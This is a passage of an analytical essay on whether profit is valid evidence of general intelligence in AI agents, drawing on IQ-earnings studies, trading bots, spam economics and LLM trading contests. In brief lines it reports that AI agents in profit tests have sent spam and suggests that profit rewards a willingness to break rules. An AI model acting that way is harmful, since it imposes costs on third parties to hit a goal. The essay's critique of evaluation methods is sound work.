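*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared wages with cognitive ability among 59,000 Swedish men who had taken a compulsory military test. Ability rose with wages over most of the range but levelled off above about €60,000 a year, at one standard deviation above average (an IQ of about 115). The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

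They favour an explanation that combines family advantage with luck that builds on itself. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, a blog post, describes a model by Denrell and Liu that shows how the luck could work. Each early success makes the next one more likely. This helps the most skilled people only a little, since they were going to succeed anyway, but it can make a moderately skilled person very successful. Moderately skilled people are also far more common, so the lucky ones among them can outnumber the highly skilled at the very top. In a business where success builds on itself, an enormous profit could then be weaker evidence of ability than a merely good one.

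Newer studies from neighbouring countries did not find the plateau. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis on Finnish men. Men at the 80th percentile of earnings scored, on average, at about the 60th percentile of ability. The average was the 68th percentile for men at the 90th percentile of earnings and the 80th for those in the top 1%, so ability rose faster near the top. Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Terviö then studied more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. In their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), they report the same steepening in both countries.

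Terviö called the difference from Sweden a mystery. One difference is that the Finnish data include business income, while the Swedish data cover wages. The Finnish and Norwegian samples are much larger and their results agree, so the plateau is probably not a general rule. This partly supports the defender's intuition about top earners.

The studies roughly agree that top earners in all three countries score about one standard deviation above average in cognitive ability. About one person in six scores that high, but by definition only one in a hundred is in the top 1% of earners. Most people who score as high as a typical top earner are therefore not top earners.

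In the Finnish and Norwegian data, very low scores are almost absent among the top earners, but some men with high scores earn very little. A very high income is therefore decent evidence that a person does not have low ability, but a low income is poor evidence that they lack high ability.

Pay at the top can also rise without the people who receive it becoming more talented. *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart* (Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg, 2018) used Swedish test scores and American data to examine the extraordinary growth of wages in finance. It found no evidence that talent in finance had improved, either on average or at the top.

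### Investors

Investment returns are closer to a profit test than salaries are. *IQ, trading behavior, and performance* (Grinblatt, Keloharju and Linnainmaa, 2012) matched Finnish men's scores on a military IQ test with records of their share trades, and found that high scorers were better at choosing shares and timing the market.

A working-paper version, *IQ and Stock Market Trading* (2011), reports that between 1995 and 2002, the portfolios of investors in the highest of nine score bands, which holds about 4% of the population, returned 14.8% a year. That was 2.2 percentage points more than investors with below-average scores earned. If the groups were equally good at investing, a gap at least that large would turn up about 8% of the time, so this result alone is not conclusive. Giving more weight to the days when more of a group's members were in the market increased the gap to 4.9 points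 and lowered that probability to 1%. The gap grew because lower scorers had tended to invest at bad times. For example, the investors still buying in around the peak in technology shares in 2000 were mostly lower scorers.

The paper also shows some of the behaviour behind the advantage. Many investors hold on to shares that have lost money because they don't want to accept the loss. High scorers did this less, and they were less inclined to buy what other investors had just bought. Intelligence could plausibly increase profit through these differences in behaviour.

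But the advantage of 2.2 percentage points is small, worth $2,200 a year on $100,000. The below-average group still earned about 85% of what the top group did, and the top group had the better return on only 53% of days. A difference this small can be detected in averages over thousands of investors, but not in one investor's balance after a few months, because luck easily outweighs it.

### Founders and rule-breaking

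Starting a business is the closest human equivalent to Suleyman's test. *Smart and Illicit* (Levine and Rubinstein, 2016) used the same national survey as Zagorsky, which has followed 12,686 Americans since they were teenagers or in their early twenties. It separated owners of incorporated businesses, which are legally distinct from their owners, from other self-employed people, such as carpenters and truck drivers. The median owner of an incorporated business earned about 50% more per hour than the median employee, while the median self-employed person in the other group earned about 15% less.

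As teenagers, the future owners of incorporated businesses had scored higher on aptitude tests, had higher self-esteem, and had taken part in more illicit activities. People who had been both "smart and illicit" were much more likely than others to start an incorporated business, and their earnings rose more when they did. The same combination was associated with lower earnings in unincorporated businesses.

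In these data, a record of rule-breaking adds a good deal to the prediction, at least in the kind of business that makes the most money, so profit there does not select for intelligence alone. A tester who runs a hundred AI agents and keeps the most profitable one may likewise be selecting partly for ability and partly for a willingness to break rules, and cannot tell from the profit how much of each. The reversal in unincorporated businesses is a further problem because it means that the traits profit selects for depend on the line of business the tester picks.

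The study measured founders' misbehaviour as teenagers, so it doesn't show that successful founders make their money illegally. A taste for risk could explain both the early misbehaviour and the decision to start a company. Levine and Rubinstein also warn that people choose whether to become owners, so the rise in earnings is not what a random person would get from incorporating. Factors other than ability and temperament clearly matter too, since women made up 48% of workers in the study's second, larger survey but only 28% of incorporated owners.

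### Why a stronger correlation would not settle it

If better data showed a correlation of 0.9 between intelligence and income, income would be an excellent way to rank people by intelligence, but profit could still be a bad test of whether an AI system is general.

Everyone in these studies already has general intelligence. Strenze describes intelligence as an "individual difference variable", which psychologists use mainly to describe how people differ. A person who scores well below average can still hold a conversation, cook dinner, learn a card game and find their way around a strange town. When two people earn different amounts, the difference reflects how much ability each has and the circumstances each is in, never a complete lack of generality like Deep Blue's.

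People who are good at arithmetic also tend to have large vocabularies, because scores on nearly all mental tests are positively correlated in people. An arithmetic test is therefore a reasonable, if rough, guide to a person's general ability. A pocket calculator would get a perfect score on the same test, but it has no vocabulary. The correlation holds among people only because everyone who takes the test has both abilities to some degree.

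In the earlier example with 1,000 AI systems, the strength of profit as evidence of general intelligence depended on how likely a generally intelligent system was to make a profit and how likely any other system was to make one. Human data can help estimate the first probability but not the second, because everyone in the samples has general intelligence.

The best reply for a defender is that human studies make the link look too weak. People are fairly similar to each other compared with the whole range of possible machines, and correlations shrink when everyone in a sample is similar. Strenze left out studies of college students for this reason. The effect can be large. If AI systems varied five times as much in general ability as people do, and everything else stayed the same, a correlation of 0.2 would become

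r = (5 × 0.2) / √(1 + 0.2² × (5² − 1)) = 1 / 1.4 ≈ 0.71,

and ability would account for about half of the variation in profit instead of 4%.

The calculation is correct, but "everything else stayed the same" assumes the point in dispute. It assumes that the pattern seen in people continues in a straight line down to systems with little or no generality, so that those systems make correspondingly little money. Data on people cannot show whether machines follow this pattern.

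Human data do bear directly on the other half of the claim, that a system which fails to make money isn't generally intelligent. The low earners in Strenze's samples, among the unincorporated owners, and among the high-scoring Finns and Norwegians all had general intelligence.

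## How narrow systems make money

Narrow programs have made money for years in financial markets, on blockchains and through junk email. These businesses give some idea of how often a system without general intelligence makes a profit, which data on people cannot show.

The arithmetic is much the same in each case. Suppose a program makes N attempts. Each attempt costs c, succeeds with probability p, and brings in g if it succeeds. The expected profit is

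N × (p × g − c).

As long as p × g is larger than c, even by a fraction of a cent, the program makes a profit on average, and a large enough N makes that profit large. Computers have always been good at repeating one action millions of times, and a program can do this without being good at anything else.

### Speed races in the stock market

High-frequency trading programs often make money by latency arbitrage, which means reacting first to public news. In an invented example of such a race, buyers are offering £9.98 for a share and a seller is asking £10.00, so the halfway point of £9.99 is a reasonable estimate of its value.

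1. The price of a related contract jumps in Chicago, which means the share is now worth about £10.01.
2. The seller's old offer of 200 shares at £10.00 is still open. The seller sends a message to cancel it, and several fast traders send orders to buy.
3. The exchange handles the messages one at a time. The first buy order gets all 200 shares, and the cancellation and the other orders fail.
4. Prices move up to £10.00 for buyers and £10.02 for sellers. The winner paid £10.00 for shares now worth about £10.01, so it has gained a penny on each, or £2 in total.

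Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, obtained nine weeks of messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange from autumn 2015. Unlike ordinary market data, these messages include failed orders, so they show who lost each race. The researchers found 537 races a day in the average share of the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies. A typical race was worth £2, and the winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The races in one share took up a total of 0.043 seconds a day but contained about 22% of its trading volume.

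At about £2 a race, that comes to roughly £1,050 a day for each FTSE 100 share. Aquilina and his co-authors estimated the total at £60 million a year for the whole British market and about $5 billion a year for the world's stock markets, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. They extrapolated the world figure from one exchange. It doesn't subtract what the firms spend on cables, microwave links and staff, so their profits are lower.

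Competition has made the programs much faster. Earlier research summarized by the Richmond Fed found that the typical opportunity in one such trade lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but was just as profitable. A firm that became ten times faster over those years may only have kept up with its competitors.

Speed also matters to market makers, firms that continually offer both to buy and to sell and earn the small difference between the two prices. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2014), the market maker Virtu Financial reported one losing day in 1,278 trading days, from January 2009 to February 2014. Yet 49.6% of its individual trades in early 2014 were not profitable.

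A program can be little better than a coin toss on each trade and still make money almost every day if it trades often enough. Virtu made about 3.2 million trades a day, and its trading income in 2013 works out at roughly 50 cents a trade, or $1.6 million a day. Suppose the result of a single trade typically varies by $100 in either direction. If the trades are independent, the variation in a day's total grows only with the square root of the number of trades, so it is about $100 × √3,200,000, or $179,000. To lose money, the program would have to fall short of its average day by about nine times that amount. Real trades are not fully independent, so this calculation is only an illustration.

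*Virtu Never Loses (Well, Almost Never)*, a Bloomberg article reposted on a trading forum, attributes the losing day to a special dividend that Virtu missed, which threw off its model. If so, the program failed on the kind of unusual event that a general system ought to handle, yet this weakness caused only one losing day in more than five years.

Virtu's programs would have passed a one-day profit test 99.9% of the time, far above the 30% chance that the earlier example gave to systems that are not general. The 99.9% figure shouldn't go into the formula, though, because Virtu is a survivor. Trading firms whose programs lose money don't go public. But a tester who invites developers to enter their best systems will also receive mostly survivors.

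### Arbitrage without a bank account

Suleyman's test needs a person to open the bank account, but a program can open its own account on a public blockchain. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, and an account on it is little more than a pair of cryptographic keys. Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, also runs small programs called smart contracts, some of which are exchanges where anyone can swap one digital token for another.

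*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) describes how bots profit from price differences on these exchanges. Suppose one person is selling a token for 2 ETH, Ethereum's currency, and another is offering 3 ETH for it. A bot can buy and sell the token in a single transaction and keep 1 ETH, minus the fee. If either trade fails, the smart contract cancels the other, so the bot is never stuck with a token it can't sell.

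In one case from November 2018, a trader offered to buy an obscure token at ten times the market rate, probably because of a typing error. A bot bought the token elsewhere on the exchange and sold it to that trader in the same transaction. The bot didn't need to know what the token was or why the price was wrong. Daian and his co-authors counted at least $6 million in revenue from only the simplest risk-free trades of this kind.

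The sums have grown since. *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (Wu, Sui and colleagues, 2025) examines bots that trade on a blockchain and then make the opposite trade on an ordinary cryptocurrency exchange. It estimates that 19 major operators took $233.8 million from 7.2 million trades between August 2023 and March 2025, or about $32 a trade. Three of the operators took about three quarters of the total. This version is harder to enter because operators need capital, fast connections and an account at the ordinary exchange.

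Operators pay part of the $233.8 million to "builders", the businesses that assemble transactions into blocks, so that figure is not profit either. Operators who worked with many builders kept a larger share of what they took than those tied to one builder, who passed most of it on and in some cases made a loss. The same trading skill could therefore appear as a profit or a loss, depending on which company in a partnership kept the money.

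On networks with low fees, some bots send transactions without first looking for an opportunity. Each transaction checks for a price difference as it runs and trades only if it finds one. *There Will Be Spam* (2026) reports that the vast majority find nothing. Wu and Öz (2026), in *To Wait or To Probe*, measured the practice on Base, a network built on top of Ethereum, between June 2025 and February 2026. Repeated blind attempts accounted for 23% of arbitrage activity there but 95% of the spam. In the formula, p is close to zero and c is so low that it hardly matters.

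The bots' income also depends on how much other people trade. *Blockspace Under Pressure* (2026) compared daily arbitrage profits with ordinary users' trading volume from January 2024 to June 2026. On average, profits rose roughly in proportion to volume, though the relationship changed a lot between half-years. If trading doubles, a bot's profit may double without any change to the bot.

Profit can also exaggerate differences in skill. *Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets* (Sarenche and Liu, 2026) models 20 bots competing in an auction where only the highest bidder gets the opportunity. In one scenario, the best bot detected almost every opportunity and typically kept 90% of an opportunity's value after execution costs, while the next nine kept 70%. The best bot earned nearly all the reward, so a tester who looked only at profit would conclude that the other 19 had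 failed, even though another bot would have captured most of the same value if the best one had been absent.

### One sale in twelve million messages

Spam, the third business, needs even less from the program. In spring 2008, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues monitored about 1.5% of the email sent by Storm, a large network of hijacked computers, to measure how often spam leads to a sale. The slides for their paper, *Spamalytics*, list 347,590,389 messages advertising a pharmacy. These led to 28 sales, or one for every 12.4 million messages.

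A blog post about the study, *value of spam* (2008), puts the revenue of the whole network at perhaps $3.5 million a year. An average order of about $100 would roughly produce that figure. If the spammer keeps half of each order and the supplier gets the rest, the most a spammer can pay for a message and still break even is

28 / 347,590,389 × $50 ≈ $0.000004,

or about $4 per million messages. A spammer who can send a million messages for $2 would pay about $700 for the whole mailing and take in $1,400. One who has to pay $20 per million would take in the same $1,400 and lose more than $5,500. The emails, the customers and the success rate are identical, and only access to cheap sending separates the profit from the loss. By post, at 50 cents a letter, the same business would need one sale in every hundred letters.

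Scams work the same way, except that g can be much larger. If each victim loses $5,000 and messages cost $2 per million, one victim per 2.5 billion messages is enough to cover the cost.

Ability probably affects a spammer's profit, but sending more emails could raise it more. Margins are thin, and the researchers thought spammers probably had to pay close attention to how they ran their campaigns. A better advertisement could double the success rate. With sending costs of $2 per million emails, going from 28 to 56 sales would raise the profit on this mailing from about $700 to $2,100. Sending ten times as many equally bad emails would raise it to about $7,000, if the success rate held up.

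Spam also shows that profit can have little to do with useful work. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide, while spam cost American businesses and consumers almost $20 billion, or about $100 for every dollar of revenue. An AI agent that has to make money has the same incentive to send spam, and some agents have done so in profit tests.

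| Business | Average takings | Number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Speed races in London | about £2 per race | 537 a day in each FTSE 100 share |
| Arbitrage between blockchain and ordinary exchanges | about $32 per trade, before paying builders | 7.2 million trades in 19 months |
| Pharmacy spam | about $8 per million messages, at $100 an order | 347.6 million messages |

### Traders with no intelligence at all

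The programs in these businesses are at least good at something. In a well-known 1993 experiment, however, the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced the human traders in a laboratory market with programs that had no trading skill and made random bids and offers. They then measured efficiency, the share of the possible total gain from trade that the traders achieved.

The programs had to follow one rule: no buyer could pay more than the item was worth to it, and no seller could accept less than its cost. With this rule, efficiency was close to 100%, about as high as with people.

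Say an item is worth $10 to a buyer and costs a seller $4. The buyer makes random bids of up to $10, the seller asks for random amounts of $4 or more, and they trade as soon as a bid is at least as high as the asking price. The price must fall between $4 and $10, so neither side can lose money even though both choose their prices at random. At $7 each gains $3, and at $9.50 the buyer gains 50 cents and the seller $5.50. Either way the total gain is $6, the most possible. With many traders, the buyers who value the item most also tend to make the highest random bids, so they get most of the items.

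In a market whose rules guarantee a profit to anyone who trades, making a profit is not evidence of any intelligence, let alone general intelligence.

Intelligence can still affect profit. Efficiency measures only the total gain, not how it is divided. A clever buyer who waited for a low offer could take most of the $6 from a random seller, so a larger profit than the random traders make could be a sign of ability. Real markets also lack the protective rule, and a program that bought shares at random prices would soon lose its money. Random traders are best used as a baseline, like the simple script suggested for Vending-Bench, so that only profit above theirs counts as evidence of ability.

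### Skill that a developer can buy

The AI researcher François Chollet offers a general explanation for cases like these in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that skill at a fixed task depends on built-in knowledge and training data as well as on intelligence. With enough of either, a developer can build a system with almost any level of skill at one task, and that system may be useless for any other. Chollet therefore defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and the amount of practice it had.

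Suppose two systems each make $1 million from trading. Engineers spent ten years writing rules for the first and tested it on decades of market data. The second had never traded before and received a page of instructions and a month to practise. In Chollet's terms, only the second has shown much intelligence, but a tester who knows only the profit can't tell the two systems apart.

A system whose skill comes from extensive training or built-in knowledge may still have general intelligence, just as a surgeon with years of training is still generally intelligent outside the operating theatre. But the system's results are not evidence either way. Chollet's standard is also difficult to apply to profit, because there is no agreed way to measure the knowledge in a large language model trained on much of the internet.

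If skill can come from the developer, a profit may be evidence of the developer's intelligence. Aquilina and his co-authors list what speed races require, including microwave links, undersea cables and buildings next to exchanges, and suggest that the most important requirement may be "high-quality human capital". Virtu had 151 employees at the end of 2013. Staff decided which markets to enter, wrote the software and set limits for every strategy. If a strategy's revenue went outside those limits, the system froze it and alerted managers. A person then had to judge whether the unexpected result was a discovery or a malfunction, because the program could not.

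Virtu's profits are therefore good evidence of general intelligence somewhere in the company. The people and programs together can notice a new market, learn its rules and build something to exploit it, but it would be a mistake to credit all of that to the programs.

An agent can deserve some credit for a profit even if people helped it. A shopkeeper relies on a bank and a supplier, and we still give the shopkeeper some credit. Here too, a fairer test is to compare the agent with a simple script that has the same help. If an agent makes $50,000 with its owner's customers and tools, and a script would have made $45,000 with them, the agent's own contribution is $5,000.

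Another check is to run the system for a long time without human maintenance. Prices, rivals and exchange rules change, and a narrow program does not adjust unless someone updates it. By early 2025, only 11 of the 23 major arbitrage operators that Wu and colleagues had identified were still active and successful. A system that stayed profitable for years in such a market without maintenance would have to be adapting in some way. That would be better evidence of generality than a large profit in the first month, though a system in a market that changes little could stay profitable without adapting.

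### When the brief is simply to make money

The best reply to these examples is that the programs could never take the test. Suleyman's agent gets money and an instruction, and an arbitrage bot can't read the instruction, choose a business or decide what to do first. If the tester gives only an open-ended instruction such as "find a way to make money", any system that passes must at least understand language, make a plan and use ordinary software.

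An open brief excludes Virtu's programs and spam networks, but it doesn't exclude an agent that finds one of these schemes and runs it. Daian and his co-authors published the code of their own arbitrage bot. An agent could download a program like that, adapt it, fund an account and let the program trade. This would show that the agent can search, follow instructions and write code. That is more than any arbitrage bot can do, but it is a small part of what running a business was supposed to test.

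Once the program is running, the size of the profit provides very little more information about the agent. If two equally capable agents copied the same good scheme, one might make $1 million in a busy month and the other $10,000 in a quiet month.

Competition makes profit somewhat better evidence of intelligence, because schemes that anyone can download tend to stop making money once many people use them. Sarenche and Liu note from earlier work that when many bots find the same opportunity, competition pushes most of its value to the validator, the computer that adds the block to the chain. An agent that arrives late with a standard bot will probably lose money on fees, so a profit from a well-known scheme suggests that the agent improved it, found a neglected market or got lucky. This inference fails when the agent's owner has an advantage that competitors can't copy, such as a faster connection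 or an arrangement with a builder. It also fails for a while whenever a new market opens, since even a crude copy can make money before rivals arrive.

The earlier example of 1,000 systems can illustrate roughly how much the open brief helps. In that example, 60 general systems and 270 others made a profit, so 18% of the profitable systems were general. Suppose 600 of the 900 systems that aren't general drop out because they can't act on a written brief. The other 300 are agents that can find and install someone else's scheme, and one in five of them, or 60, makes money from it. Now 60 of the 120 profitable systems, or 50%, are general. The probabilities are invented, but going from 18% to 50% would be a large improvement, even though half of the profitable systems would still not be general.

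Reading the agent's logs would help more, because they would show whether it compared several businesses, noticed problems and changed its plan, or installed a bot in the first hour and did nothing afterwards. The tester would then judge the agent mainly by how it worked and treat the profit as a supporting detail.

### Several unrelated businesses

Requiring a second, unrelated business made profit stronger evidence in the earlier example, and it also helps screen out copiers. If the 60 general systems that passed the open brief again have a 60% chance of profit and the 60 copiers have a 20% chance, 36 general systems and 12 copiers pass. General systems then make up 75% of those left. A third business with the same odds raises their share to 90%.

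People who open restaurants and shops mostly copy what others do. An agent that could find a working scheme and adapt it well in every new trade, with different customers, laws and suppliers, would need many of the abilities that "general intelligence" refers to, even if it too was mostly copying.

The result depends heavily on what counts as "unrelated". In 2013 Virtu earned about 27% of its adjusted trading income from shares in the Americas, 23% from commodities and 20% from currencies. It used the same method in all three, but a tester could easily count them as separate businesses. If the copiers' scheme has a 90% chance of working again in the second market, 54 copiers and 36 general systems pass. Only 40% of the systems that pass are general, so the second profit makes generality less likely than it was after the first.

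The tester should therefore choose businesses that make money in very different ways, whatever they sell. Blind arbitrage on a blockchain and pharmacy spam both depend on attempts that cost almost nothing, even though they look like very different trades. A café and a translation agency would be a better pair, because neither can make up for poor work with millions of cheap attempts. The tester should also announce the businesses only after developers have submitted their systems. Otherwise a developer could build three narrow programs and a simple switch that picks the right one.

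The remaining drawback is that a stricter test rejects more of the general systems. With a 60% chance of profit in each business, only about 22 of the original 100 would make a profit in all three. Counting successes across a larger number of businesses would be fairer than requiring a profit in every one. Over ten businesses, a general system in this example would make a profit in about six and a copier in about two.

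## Luck and market exposure in trading results

An agent can also make money without any scheme, because it was lucky or because prices were rising anyway. This matters most in trading, which is also the easiest profit test to set up, since a tester needs little more than an account and a price feed. To learn anything about an agent from its trading profit, the tester has to work out how much of it came from the agent's decisions.

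### What a return is made of

Financial economists split a return like this:

R − F = α + β × (M − F) + ε

- R is the agent's return over some period, such as a day.
- F is the risk-free rate, the interest on safe government bills.
- M is the return of the whole market, usually that of an index fund.
- β (beta) is the agent's market exposure. An agent with half its money in an index fund and half in cash has a beta of 0.5. If it borrows to hold twice as much of the fund as it has money, its beta is 2.
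- α (alpha) is the average return that market exposure does not explain.
- ε (epsilon) is noise, or luck, which averages out to zero over a long enough time.

Suppose cash pays 4% in a year, the market returns 14% and an agent returns 13%, which is 9 points more than cash. If the agent's beta is 0.6, market exposure accounts for 6 of those points and the other 3 are alpha and luck. If its beta is 1.2, market exposure should have earned it 12 points, so it did 3 points worse than an index fund with the same exposure.

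Anyone can get market exposure by buying an index fund, so the profit from it is not evidence of intelligence. Researchers often subtract the returns from other exposures that are easy to copy, such as a preference for small companies or for shares that have recently gone up.

### How long skill takes to show

Separating alpha from luck takes a long time. The Sharpe ratio measures return relative to risk. It is the average yearly return above the risk-free rate, divided by volatility (how much yearly returns typically vary). A trader who beats the risk-free rate by an average of 10 percentage points a year with 10% volatility has a Sharpe ratio of 1. That is very good compared with the US stock market's long-run ratio of around 0.4.

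After T years, the uncertainty in a trader's average return is the volatility divided by √T. The t-statistic is the average return divided by that uncertainty, and researchers usually want it to be at least 2 before they rule out luck. This gives

t ≈ Sharpe ratio × √T.

A trader with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 needs about four years to reach a t-statistic of 2, and one with a ratio of 0.5 needs about 16. These figures are optimistic because skilled traders can have bad luck. After four years, the trader with a ratio of 1 has only an even chance of a t-statistic above 2, and would need nearly eight years for an 80% chance.

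In a 17-day contest, √T is about 0.22, so a trader needs a Sharpe ratio above 9. Virtu's high-frequency programs could reach that ratio with their millions of trades a day, but it is unrealistic for a language model that makes a few dozen.

### Six models and 17 days

The best-known contest of this length was the first season of Alpha Arena, in October and November 2025. Nof1, the company that ran it, describes the rules in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. Six leading models each got $10,000 of real money to trade contracts on six cryptocurrencies. Every two or three minutes, each model received prices and its account details and decided whether to buy, sell or hold. It could bet on rising or falling prices and use leverage to take positions much larger than its account.

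Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) reports the returns, which work out to these final balances:

| Model | Developer | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | $12,232 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | $6,919 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | $5,470 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | $4,329 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | $3,734 |

ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the same top two but gives different balances for the other four, and ranks Gemini ahead of Grok. The differences may be due to timing, since accounts with this much leverage can change a lot in a few hours.

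Nof1's description of one trade by Claude shows how leverage magnifies luck. On October 19, Claude had about $10,300 and used leverage to buy $67,000 worth of Bitcoin. Bitcoin rose 2.6% over the next 16 hours, which added about $1,750, or 17%, to the account. If the price had first fallen by 1.5%, an automatic order would have closed the position at a loss of about $1,000. Claude was up 23% early on October 20 but finished the contest down 31%.

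Around October 27, DeepSeek and Qwen had each more than doubled their money. Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, simulated traders that made random decisions with the same cryptocurrencies, similar leverage and a similar number of trades. The random traders did as well as the leading model about 10% of the time.

That is weaker evidence of skill than it may sound, because Ross was looking at the best of six entrants. If each of six random traders has a 10% chance of doing that well, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. Traders who hold the same coins tend to win and lose together, which would lower the figure somewhat. Soon afterwards the market turned and all the models started losing money. Ross concluded that none of the final results looked better than random trading.

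Some of the losses came from trading fees rather than bad luck. Gemini made 238 trades, while Qwen made only 43. Suppose a model's positions are five times its account and it pays 0.1% of each position in fees. Each trade then costs 0.5% of the remaining account, so fees use up 19% of the account after 43 trades and 70% after 238. The fee level is hypothetical, but trading too often reliably loses money, and a short contest can reveal that habit much sooner than it can reveal skill.

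The models may have had trading skill, because even an excellent trader's results would look random after 17 days. The results are also poor evidence about general ability, because the models saw only numbers and no news, and Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, said at the time that language models handle such data badly. Nof1 warned that early successes could be luck and that the samples were small.

### Later contests

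In the next season, in late 2025, eight models traded tokens that track US technology shares. Each model got $10,000 in each of four contests with different rules. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that only six of the 32 accounts made a profit and that the accounts together lost about a third of their money. As of late November 2026, the second full season had not started.

Grok 4.20 had the best of the 32 results, a gain of 34.6% in the contest where models could see how their rivals were doing. According to Sina, its return over all four contests was 12.1%. If 32 traders have equal skill and independent luck, the best will typically finish about two standard deviations above the average, a result that would look statistically significant on its own.

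The models' behaviour was also unstable. Qwen won the first season with 43 trades but made 1,418 in a later contest, which Grok won with 158.

ThinkAdvisor reports that a blogger who tracked 11 AI trading contests found at least one profitable model in each, but the median model made money in only two. Someone who read only about the winners would think that AI models usually make money by trading.

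Public contests may also be biased in the other direction, by missing the best agents. Magis' blog post *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It* calls the public results so far indistinguishable from random, but as its title suggests, anyone with a working trading agent has good reason to keep quiet about it.

### Ninety-one runs and no alpha

A much more careful test came out in November 2026. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, had six models trade 56 large American companies in three periods: the rising market of 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. Each run worked as follows:

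1. The model starts with $100,000 of simulated money and can hold up to ten stocks, without borrowing or betting on falling prices.
2. After every fifth trading day, it receives prices, indicators, its own holdings and any headlines published by then.
3. It replies with a list of orders, which the simulation fills at the next morning's opening price, minus costs.
4. At the end, a regression splits the daily returns into alpha and four exposures: to the market, to small companies, to growth companies and to recent winners.

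None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, and the largest absolute t-statistic was 1.79. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. In the median run, market and style exposure made up 78% of the return, measured by the absolute size of its parts.

In a falling market, low exposure to stocks can look like skill. In 2022, Gemini 3.5 Flash lost 8.4% on average, while an S&P 500 index fund lost 18.6%. The model lost less mainly because it held less stock. Its beta was 0.46, so market exposure alone would have produced a loss of roughly 8%. After also adjusting for other exposures, its average alpha was −8.9% a year.

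Deciding how much stock to hold is itself a skill, but these models did it badly during the crash and recovery of 2020. On average, they had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak in February, 14% at its low in March, and 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery. A simple rule that follows price trends made 67.4% that year and 19.0% in 2026, more than any of the models.

Results also varied by chance from run to run. Each run had a random seed, a number that sets random choices such as the aliases that hid the stocks' names. Two runs of the same model in the same period, with only the seed changed, finished 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart, so a single run of each is not enough to rank most of them.

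One sentence in the prompt could affect returns more than the choice of model. In a smaller study with nine stocks and funds, Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% of its money in cash. The instruction raised its return by 11.9 points in 2022 and lowered it by 21.4 points in 2020. A tester who compared the two versions in only one of those years would mistake the effect of caution for a difference in ability.

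Wang's agents may also have remembered 2020 and 2022 from their training, which should have made it easier to profit. When GPT-5.6 Luna was asked how individual stocks had moved in 2022 and given no data, its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements. Such memory often produces false profits when researchers test trading agents on past prices. Sury's *Keeping Humans in the Loop* describes a study where returns that sometimes reached thousands of percent collapsed once the test moved to dates after the model's training data ended.

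Timing errors in a test can also create false profits. Wang tested a simple rule of buying a stock after good company news and betting against it after bad news. The rule gained 0.32% a trade when the test matched headlines to prices by date, because many headlines had come out after that day's market close. With the correct publication times and trades made at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.07% a trade.

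These results are strong evidence against treating such agents' returns as skill, but Wang tested only small and mid-size models, not the most capable ones available. The uncertainty in a single run's alpha was also about 7.2% a year, so a model would have needed an alpha of around 14% to be distinguishable from luck. The average over all runs is a better test, and it suggests that these models have little or no positive alpha.

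### Trading results and general ability

Three studies have compared models' trading results with their scores on other tests, and none found a strong link.

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models over 50 trading days in 2025. The models traded American shares and bet on Polymarket, a site for betting on events such as elections and interest rate changes. The rank correlation between their returns and their scores on LMArena, a site that ranks models by which answers people prefer, was 0.054 for shares and −0.38 for Polymarket. There was almost no correlation between a model's Sharpe ratios in the two markets.

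Over the same ten weeks, all 21 models made money from shares, but only four made money on Polymarket. GPT-4.1 had the highest return from shares, 6.3%, but lost 34% on Polymarket. A tester who counted any profit as a pass would have passed every model on shares and failed most of them on Polymarket.

*TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu et al., 2026) compared 12 models' trading scores with their scores on professional tasks from 44 occupations. The correlation was 0.36 for trading overall, but half of that score came from questions about options, not from profit. For cryptocurrency trading alone, the correlation was 0.16. Seven of the 12 models had almost identical cryptocurrency scores however the researchers altered the price data, probably because they hardly traded or just bought and held. A correlation is weak evidence about ability when more than half the models barely differ. Gemma3-27B had the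 best cryptocurrency score but came tenth overall.

In the third study, *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave several models $10,000 each in simulated money to trade American shares for seven weeks from November 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 77.2 on four general benchmarks and made 0.7%. GPT-5 averaged 73.5 and lost 1.0%. DeepSeek-V3 had a lower average than either and made 14.2%. An S&P 500 fund made about 4.3%.

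Jiang and colleagues call this a paradox and attribute it to faults in the stronger models' reasoning, such as repeating opinions that prices already reflect. The faults may be real, but the returns are not evidence of them. A trader needs an annualized Sharpe ratio above 5 to reach a t-statistic of 2 in seven weeks, and each model had only one account. DeepSeek-V3 also beat the two funds the study used to represent expert human investors, which gained about 10% and 8%, but few people would conclude from seven weeks of trading that it is the better investor.

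### Why noise hides a correlation

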